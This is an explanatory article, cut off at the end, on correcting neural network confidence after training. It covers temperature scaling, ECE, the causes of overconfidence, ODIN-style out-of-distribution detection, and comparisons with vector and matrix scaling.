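# Temperature scaling and ODIN: correcting neural network confidence after training

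## Overconfidence, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for that class, which users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. This can mislead them, because the confidence may be much higher than the share of answers that are right, and because the network outputs a confidence even for images that belong to none of its classes.

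Temperature scaling and ODIN, both from 2017, correct a network's confidence after training without changing its weights. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number so that confidence matches accuracy. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, an out-of-distribution detector. ODIN uses a much larger divisor and slightly alters the image itself, so that familiar and unfamiliar images get different scores.

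Both problems matter most where someone acts on the model's confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance. People may not think to question the prediction, whereas low confidence would have given them the chance to step in.

### From logits to confidence

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and feed it a photograph of a cat. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

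p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 84.4%. This confidence is also called the maximum softmax probability.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three would not change the probabilities. But dividing logits of 8, 4 and 2 by 4 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence in "cat" from 98% to 63%. The temperature, T, is a positive number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when it is below 1, but the class with the highest probability stays the same.

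### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the confidence.

Researchers cannot measure calibration exactly on a finite test set because few predictions have identical confidence, so they group them into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it and an underconfident one lies above it.

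The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single figure, the average gap between accuracy and confidence weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a ten-class classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
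|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.105, or 10.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, which is typical because most of a trained network's predictions fall there.

The measured ECE depends somewhat on how it is computed. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues used 100 in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The latter group warned that binning can lower ECE by hiding gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel within a bin, while having few predictions per bin adds noise that raises it. In one family of networks, ECE appeared to rise or fall with classification error depending on the number of bins. Small differences in ECE between two papers therefore deserve little weight.

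A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. If ten classes are equally common, a network that gives every class 10% on every image is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help identify any image. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, does penalise such a network. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL). For the cat photograph above, it is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. If the same logits had come from a photograph of a dog, it would be −ln 0.114, or about 2.17.

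*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-entropy as the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is how much the best possible recalibration of the outputs would lower the loss, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. For the network that always answers 10%, all of the loss is refinement error.

### Why training on cross-entropy produces overconfidence

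Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the network's outputs equal the true class probabilities, so minimising it should produce calibration if the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough. But training sets are finite, and training usually makes many full passes, called epochs, over them.

Doubling the logits in the example from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 cuts the loss on the cat photograph from 0.17 to 0.02, but raises the loss on a dog photograph with the same logits from 2.17 to 4.02. If 84% of all images with these logits show cats and the rest show dogs, the original confidence was about right, and doubling the logits raises the average loss from 0.49 to 0.66. But once the network classifies every training image correctly, the training set contains no such dogs, so scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss.

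*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple case, in which a linear classifier is trained on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. It proves that the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, because the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, has no minimum at any finite set of weights. After t steps, the size of the weights grows in proportion to log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. The direction of the weights settles very slowly on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Accuracy depends only on this direction, but confidence also depends on the size of the weights, so further training can improve the classifier's decisions and inflate its confidence at the same time.

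Most of that theorem does not apply to deep networks, but experiments on them show the same drift. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise, and so did the ECE. The cross-entropy rose only on misclassified images and kept falling on correctly classified ones. The softmax outputs grew more peaked on both groups, so the network became steadily more confident even in its wrong answers.

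If this account is right, overconfidence should appear on new images but not on the training set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. Across a range of architectures, ECE on the training set stayed close to zero, and the difference between test ECE and training ECE never exceeded the difference between test error and training error. They also compared two ways of training on a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. When the networks made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, they began well calibrated and then became overconfident, until test ECE nearly equalled test error. (A network that is 100% confident about everything has an ECE equal to its error rate.) With fresh images at every pass, ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. The bound on the difference between test and training ECE is empirical and has not been proved, but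 it explains why more data and stronger data augmentation often help calibration.

Overconfidence has causes other than memorising the training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-Parametrization for Over-Confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and the samples far outnumber the parameters. They also constructed a different activation function and loss for which the fitted classifier is underconfident at some probability levels, so whether a classifier is over- or underconfident depends partly on the model.

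### The observations of 2017

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. To test whether this still held, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet (a 1998 convolutional design) with a 110-layer ResNet (a 2016 design) on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

| Network | Test error | ECE |
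|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% |

The newer network made far fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets tested.

Guo and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Making a ResNet deeper, or giving it more filters per layer, lowered its error but raised its ECE. Batch normalization, a technique that stabilises the values passing between layers during training, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever learning rate they chose. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. By then it had become common to train with very little weight decay. They did not claim to have shown causes, but the weight decay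 result fits the mechanism above, since the penalty directly opposes the growth of the weights.

In one training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they observed that test error and test cross-entropy both fell when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. Cross-entropy then rose again, the usual sign of overfitting, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Anyone choosing a network by accuracy would have kept the later, more overconfident version. Similarly, Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, for a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest total loss was best for neither.

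### How calibration has changed since

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, a departure from the trend Guo and colleagues described. Two of the best were the Vision Transformer, which uses an architecture first built for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture mattered most.

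Some later models tend to be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three high-accuracy image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. On four medical imaging datasets, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. It is hard to draw a general rule from these results, so it is safer to measure each network's calibration on the data it will be used on.

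Large language models are a clearer case, because their pretraining is close to the fresh-data condition in the experiment of Carrell and colleagues. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and typically sees most of its training text once, so a confident error on new text raises the training loss just as it would raise the loss on a test set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) links this loss to calibration by arguing that if raising or lowering all of the model's higher probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, then training has not yet reached a local minimum, and training a sufficiently powerful model should already have made that adjustment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities of pretrained models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the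 answer is a single token.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task, can undo this. It usually uses a smaller dataset, often with several passes over it. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions that they had sorted by whether the model could already answer them. On questions it could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on new material the two rose together. Even a small share of familiar questions in the training data made calibration worse. Removing them did not reliably help, since deleting a quarter of them improved ECE on one dataset and worsened it on another.

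### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The discussion so far covers in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as a street scene given to the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes, come from a different source. The network has no correct answer to give for these inputs, so comparing its confidence with its accuracy is not useful. OOD detection instead requires a score that is higher for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs, so that a threshold can separate them.

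Researchers commonly report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. Suppose four familiar images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.95 and 0.60. The familiar image scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If 40 out of 100 OOD street scenes pass that threshold, FPR95 is 40%.

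The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed accepting an input when its maximum softmax probability is high and rejecting it otherwise, and tested this on images, text and speech. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did much worse when the new data resembled the training data. With a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, it separated that text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the baseline as still hard to beat across the board.

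One of their results shows how much calibration and out-of-distribution detection differ. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which was useless as a probability because the images contained no digits. Real digits usually received even higher confidence, however, so ranking images by confidence separated digits from noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%.

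Two invented classifiers make the separation complete. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives all familiar images one confidence and all unfamiliar images another.

| | Confidence, familiar | Accuracy, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.80 | 80% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0.99 | 70% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1 |

Suppose classifier A is perfectly calibrated on familiar images but gives every unfamiliar image a higher confidence than any of them, while classifier B is badly overconfident but gives every familiar image a higher confidence than any unfamiliar one. A rule that turned 0.99 into 0.70 and 0.95 into 0.50 would repair B's calibration and leave its AUROC at 1, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, no rule that preserves the order of the confidences can improve A's detection. Temperature can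 change that order when there are three or more classes, because it acts on all the logits.

### Correcting a network after training or during it

Temperature scaling, ODIN and the maximum softmax probability baseline are post-hoc methods, which work on a trained network without changing its weights. Training-time methods instead change the loss, labels, data or architecture used to train the network.

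Post-hoc methods need little computation. Temperature scaling requires only a calibration set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training, and Guo and colleagues could fit the temperature in a fraction of a second. "Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks", which introduced ODIN, gives two reasons for leaving the weights unchanged. Unfamiliar images vary endlessly, so adding them to the training set would make retraining computationally demanding and still cover only some of the variety. A network that had to both classify familiar images and recognise unfamiliar ones might also have to be much larger.

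A post-hoc correction must work with what the network has already learned. A function applied only to the output probabilities can reduce calibration error but not refinement error, because if the network produces identical outputs for two groups of images, no later adjustment of those outputs can distinguish the groups. ODIN partly avoids this limit by altering the image and running it through the network again, which yields information that the first outputs did not contain. Training-time methods can change the internal features, but they require a new training run and sometimes reduce accuracy.

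## How temperature scaling is fitted and what it does

Temperature scaling applies the softmax to logits divided by the temperature T:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here q_k is the corrected probability of class k. The same T applies to every class and every input. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, which amounts to using T = 1, and then freeze its weights.
2. Run the network on a calibration set and store the logits and true label of each example.
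3. Find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by this T before the softmax.

The calibration set can be the validation set developers already hold back for choosing training settings. Guo and colleagues assume it comes from the same source as the training data and the inputs the network will receive in use.

Step 3 never requires running the network again, because changing T does not change the stored logits. The method also works if a system outputs only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to add up to 1 is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. The cat photograph from the previous section had probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At a temperature of 2 the power is 1/2, and the square roots of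 these probabilities are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205. Dividing each by their sum gives 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, the same probabilities that the softmax gives for the halved logits.

### Raising and lowering the temperature

The table gives results for the same photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, at five temperatures. The last column is the entropy, −Σ_k q_k ln q_k, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With three classes, it reaches its maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10, when all are equally likely.

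| T | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 39.1% | 32.0% | 28.9% | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |

"Cat" remains the top class at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order. Temperature scaling therefore does not change the network's accuracy. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top class approaches 1. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. ODIN uses a temperature of 1,000, which is too high to be useful for calibration.

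Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy always rises with T, unless all the logits are equal. The same is true of most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. This holds for each input separately, but averages over many inputs can behave differently. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 99% on 40 images and 20% on another 60, so the average is 51.6%. At T = 2 the two probabilities become 90.9% and 33.3%, and the average rises to 56.3%. Each prediction is now less certain, but the overall mix of cats and dogs that the classifier predicts is less even.

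Temperature scaling changes a prediction less than other ways of making it equally uncertain, if the change is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k), between the new probabilities q and the original p. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to p is always a temperature-scaled version of p, provided that p has a single most likely class and gives every class a nonzero probability. In one of Mattei and Loureiro's illustrations, the original probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, and the target entropy is 0.9. The closest distribution with that entropy is about 12%, 26% and 62%, which corresponds to a temperature of about 2.7. The calibration set is still needed to determine how much entropy the predictions should have.

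### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two classes whose logits always differ by 4. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), applied to the difference between the logits, so every prediction has a confidence of sigmoid(4), or 98.2%. Suppose also that only 80% of the predictions on the calibration set are right.

If temperature scaling changes the confidence to c, the average cross-entropy is −0.8 ln c − 0.2 ln(1 − c). This is lowest when c = 0.8, so the best temperature solves sigmoid(4/T) = 0.8. Inverting the sigmoid gives 4/T = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so T = 4 / ln 4 ≈ 2.885.

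| | T = 1 | T = 2.885 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98.2% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Loss on each correct prediction | 0.018 | 0.223 |
| Loss on each wrong prediction | 4.018 | 1.609 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| ECE | 18.2 points | 0 |

The higher temperature raises the loss slightly on correct predictions and lowers it a lot on wrong ones. The average falls by 0.318, which is the calibration error in the original loss. Every prediction has the same logit gap, so if the classifier is equally accurate on both classes, the remaining 0.500 is all refinement error.

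### Finding the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the cross-entropy on the calibration set is a convex function of β. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. The slope of the graph also has a simple form:

dL/dβ = (1/β) × (observed cross-entropy − expected cross-entropy)

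The observed cross-entropy, L, is the average loss on the true labels. The expected cross-entropy is what the average loss would be if the labels occurred with the probabilities the scaled model gives them, which equals the average entropy of the model's predictions.

In the worked example, the expected cross-entropy at T = 1 is only 0.090, because a model that was right 98.2% of the time would rarely have a large loss. The observed cross-entropy is 0.818. Because this is higher than expected, the slope is positive, and reducing β (raising T) lowers the loss. At T = 2.885, the expected and observed values are both 0.500 and the slope is zero.

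As Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the entropy of the unscaled predictions fell steadily and the best temperature rose throughout. After scaling, the entropy and the cross-entropy on the validation set were equal, as the formula implies. A rising temperature is expected if training keeps inflating the logits.

Temperature scaling can also be derived by maximizing entropy. The zero-slope condition is equivalent to requiring that the average logit of the true class equal the average logit predicted by the model's probabilities. Of all the ways to assign probabilities that meet this requirement, temperature scaling has the highest total entropy. In this sense it assumes as little as possible beyond the average true-class logit, which is the only information it takes from the labels.

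The loss is convex in 1/T but not in T, though it has a single minimum either way. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues found that most existing code searched over T with a general-purpose optimiser, which sometimes settled on a poor value. They recommend bisection, which checks the sign of the slope at the midpoint of a range, discards the half that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats. Their version takes 30 steps.

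The same group, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, later compared several implementations of temperature scaling in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), using 1,365 experiments on tabular data (rows of numbers and categories, as in a spreadsheet). Their own implementation lowered the average test cross-entropy by 0.0148, while the original code by Guo and colleagues raised it by 0.0278 because it did not always converge. The maintainers have since fixed the fault. If temperature scaling increases the loss on a reasonably large calibration set, it is worth checking the optimiser before concluding that the method doesn't work.

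### Calibration sets that are too small

Exactly one temperature minimises the loss if the network misclassifies at least one example in the calibration set and its logits are more informative than guessing. If it makes no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, so fitting pushes every confidence towards 100%. The same effect makes networks overconfident during training.

A classifier that gets every calibration example right is more likely to have a small calibration set than an easy task. Fitting one parameter takes far less data than training a neural network, but with too few examples the fitted temperature is unreliable. Suppose the classifier in the worked example, which is right 80% of the time, has a calibration set of 10 images. It has an 11% chance of classifying all 10 correctly, in which case T goes to 0. With 9 correct the fitted temperature is 1.82, and with 7 correct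 it is 4.72. With 1,000 images, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 1.3 points of 80%, which puts T between 2.7 and 3.1.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never make the network more confident. Scaling would then be unable to correct the underconfidence that some recent image models show. Berta and colleagues instead blend the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution, using weights of n/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1) respectively, where n is the number of calibration examples. For two classes and 10 examples, this caps the confidence at about 95.5%. The cap rises with n.

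### Matching accuracy instead of minimising the loss

Cross-entropy is the usual criterion for choosing T, but *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the temperature at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so bisection works here too. In the worked example, this criterion gives the same T, 2.885, because all the predictions have the same confidence.

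Matching the averages is a weaker requirement than calibration, because overconfidence on some images could cancel out underconfidence on others. Still, the two ways of fitting T gave very similar results on real image data.

| Dataset and network | T, cross-entropy | T, expectation consistency | ECE before | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
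| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

Clarté and colleagues found larger differences when they fitted a logistic regression to synthetic two-class data, where they controlled how the labels were generated. When the true class probabilities followed the model's logistic form, the two methods had almost the same ECE. When the true probabilities instead jumped from 0 to 1/2 to 1, the fitted temperatures differed by up to about 30%, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. They suggest that this is because minimising cross-entropy finds the most likely temperature on the assumption that a softmax generated the labels, so it does less well when that assumption is badly wrong. They could not explain why the two methods agree so closely on real images.

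In the network that Clarté and colleagues examined most closely, neither method gave a temperature close to the one with the lowest ECE. They did not regard this as a defect, since a low ECE alone does not make a classifier useful.

### From Platt scaling to matrix scaling

Temperature scaling is older than its name. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter formula to test whether probabilities for a binary outcome were calibrated. If the best-fitting value of the parameter, β, is 1, the probabilities need no correction. If β is between 0 and 1, Cox said the probabilities "vary too much", which we would now call overconfidence. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check models that predict patients' outcomes.

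The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its possible states. The negative logit corresponds to a state's energy. At high temperatures the system is about equally likely to be in any state, and at low temperatures it settles into the one with the lowest energy.

Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling by simplifying Platt scaling. John Platt proposed that method in 1999 for support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier that outputs a score instead of a probability. Platt scaling handles two classes, turning a score z into the probability sigmoid(az + b), with a and b fitted on held-out data. The factor a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them all towards one class.

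Guo and colleagues extended this to many classes in three ways. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K numbers. Each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, so the method can learn, for example, that a high score for "fox" is partly evidence for "dog". Vector scaling requires W to be diagonal, so each class has its own factor and constant. Temperature scaling uses one factor for all classes and no constants.

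| Method | Parameters, K classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

The two larger methods can change the predicted class. If the logits for cat and dog are 4 and 3, and vector scaling halves only the cat logit, they become 2 and 3, and the prediction switches to dog. Mattei and Loureiro prove that every linear rescaling Wz + b changes the top class for some set of logits, unless it is equivalent to temperature scaling.

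The proof applies the rescaling to logits with ties. When all the logits are 0, every class ties for first place. The classes must still tie after rescaling, so all the constants in b must be equal. Similar tests with two or three classes tied at 1 and the rest at 0 show that the off-diagonal entries within each column of W must be equal, and that the diagonal entry must exceed them by the same amount, β, in every column. The rescaling therefore multiplies all the logits by β and then adds the same quantity to each, and this addition does not change the softmax output.

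Any more flexible method that is guaranteed to keep the predictions must therefore be nonlinear. One option is to let the temperature depend on the input. However, the theorem covers every possible input, so a particular matrix may still leave all the predictions on a given dataset unchanged. If a matrix does change some predictions, some of those changes may be improvements.

### The comparison of 2017

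Guo and colleagues tested all three methods, along with histogram binning, on image and text classifiers. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of calibration examples in that bin that were classified correctly. For more than two classes, it does this for each class separately and then rescales the results. The table gives the ECE for five of their nineteen combinations of dataset and network.

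| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| Bird species (200 classes), ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% | 4.34% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge | 4.36% |
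| News articles (20 classes), 3-layer network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |

With one parameter, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet by more than 90% and that of the ImageNet ResNet by about two thirds. It was the best or close to the best method in most of the image experiments, although histogram binning beat it on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. On a set of Reuters news stories, it raised the ECE from an already low 0.85% to 0.91%.

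The more flexible methods could also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's error rate was 27.83% both before and after temperature scaling. It rose to 34.78% with histogram binning and 38.77% with matrix scaling. On ImageNet, histogram binning raised the error of the ResNet-152 from 22.31% to 48.1%. Vector scaling barely changed the error in most cases and lowered it slightly on a few datasets.

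### Why one parameter beat thousands

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its best fit on the calibration set always has a loss at least as low. It did worse on the test set because it overfitted. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues fitted 10,100 parameters with 5,000 calibration images, or about two parameters per image. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, compares matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network. Training such a layer on a small dataset can cause the same overfitting that made the network overconfident. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, so matrix scaling had just 110 parameters to fit with the same number of images, and it did almost as well as temperature scaling.

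Overfitting does not fully explain why vector scaling failed to outperform temperature scaling. Vector scaling has only 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and could have fitted a better correction if one existed. Guo and colleagues found that its learned scaling factors were nearly equal across classes, which made it effectively the same as temperature scaling. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". This fits the account of overconfidence in the previous section. If training mainly inflates the overall size of the logits, then dividing them all by one number corrects most of the overconfidence.

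Theory supports this only under narrow conditions. In their early-stopping paper, Berta and colleagues analysed a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread, and found that some temperature removes the calibration error without changing the refinement error. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a constant, as in Platt scaling. In a later paper, they showed that if the classes have different spreads, the correct adjustment also contains the square of the logit, which neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling includes.

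The extra terms helped on average across 2,184 experiments on two-class tabular data. Temperature scaling alone lowered the average cross-entropy by 0.0142. Adding a constant increased the reduction to 0.0154, and also adding the squared term increased it to 0.0181. With two classes, even the largest of these corrections has only three parameters, so there is little danger of overfitting.

### Matrix scaling with penalties

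Penalising the parameters of matrix scaling should help if it fails because it overfits, but Guo and colleagues expected any method with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set even with penalties. Kull and colleagues made an early attempt in 2019 with Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling that penalises the constants and the off-diagonal entries. It still overfitted on CIFAR-100 in tests by Berta and colleagues, which partly supports Guo and colleagues' expectation, although the tests used the method's default settings to save time.

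Their own method, structured matrix scaling, starts from temperature scaling and departs from it only when the data justify it. It first fits a temperature and rescales the logits. It then fits a matrix and constants to adjust the rescaled logits further, with a penalty in the loss for any change they make. With K classes and n calibration examples, the default penalty is K/n times the sum of squares of the class-specific adjustments, plus K/n times the sum of squares of the constants. For the matrix's off-diagonal entries, which let one class's logit affect another's, the multiplier is K(K − 1)/n.

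With 5,000 calibration images, the penalty multiplier for the off-diagonal entries is 0.018 for 10 classes and 1.98 for 100 classes. With many classes and few images, these entries therefore stay near zero, and the result stays close to temperature or vector scaling. As the calibration set grows, the penalties shrink and the matrix can differ more from these simpler methods. Fitting the temperature first matters because the same penalty would otherwise affect a very confident network differently from a less confident one.

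The next table gives the average change in test cross-entropy over the 1,365 tabular experiments, which covered 65 datasets and seven types of model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Without penalties | With structured penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | (not needed) |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | −0.0210 |

Without penalties, results got worse as the number of parameters grew, as in 2017, and matrix scaling raised the test loss on almost half of the datasets. Adding penalties reversed the order. Dirichlet calibration, at −0.0089, did worse than temperature scaling. When Berta and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset, only structured matrix scaling beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Temperature scaling was not significantly better than no calibration. It had less to correct here than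 it would in a typical image network, since most of the models were tree-based models or small networks whose training had stopped at the lowest validation loss.

On deep image networks the advantage was much smaller. This table shows the change in test cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling, no penalties | Structured matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.204 | −0.273 |
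| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | −0.608 |
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | +28.982 | −0.970 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | +25.516 | −0.869 |

For the three newer networks, a single temperature achieved about 99% of the improvement that structured matrix scaling did. The extra parameters made a large difference only for LeNet, the 1998 design, where they doubled the improvement. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues did not fit a matrix, which would have needed more than a million parameters. Vector scaling with penalties lowered the loss of a ResNet-152 by 0.049, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling.

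Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers because it cannot change their predictions. The image results also support this choice, because a more flexible method had little left to improve. Structured matrix scaling is better for tabular data, or for a network whose errors differ from class to class, if users can accept some changed predictions.

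## Where a single temperature falls short

Using one fitted temperature for every later input rests on four assumptions:

- The calibration set resembles the data the network will receive in use.
- Its labels are right.
- It is large enough.
- One correction suits every input.

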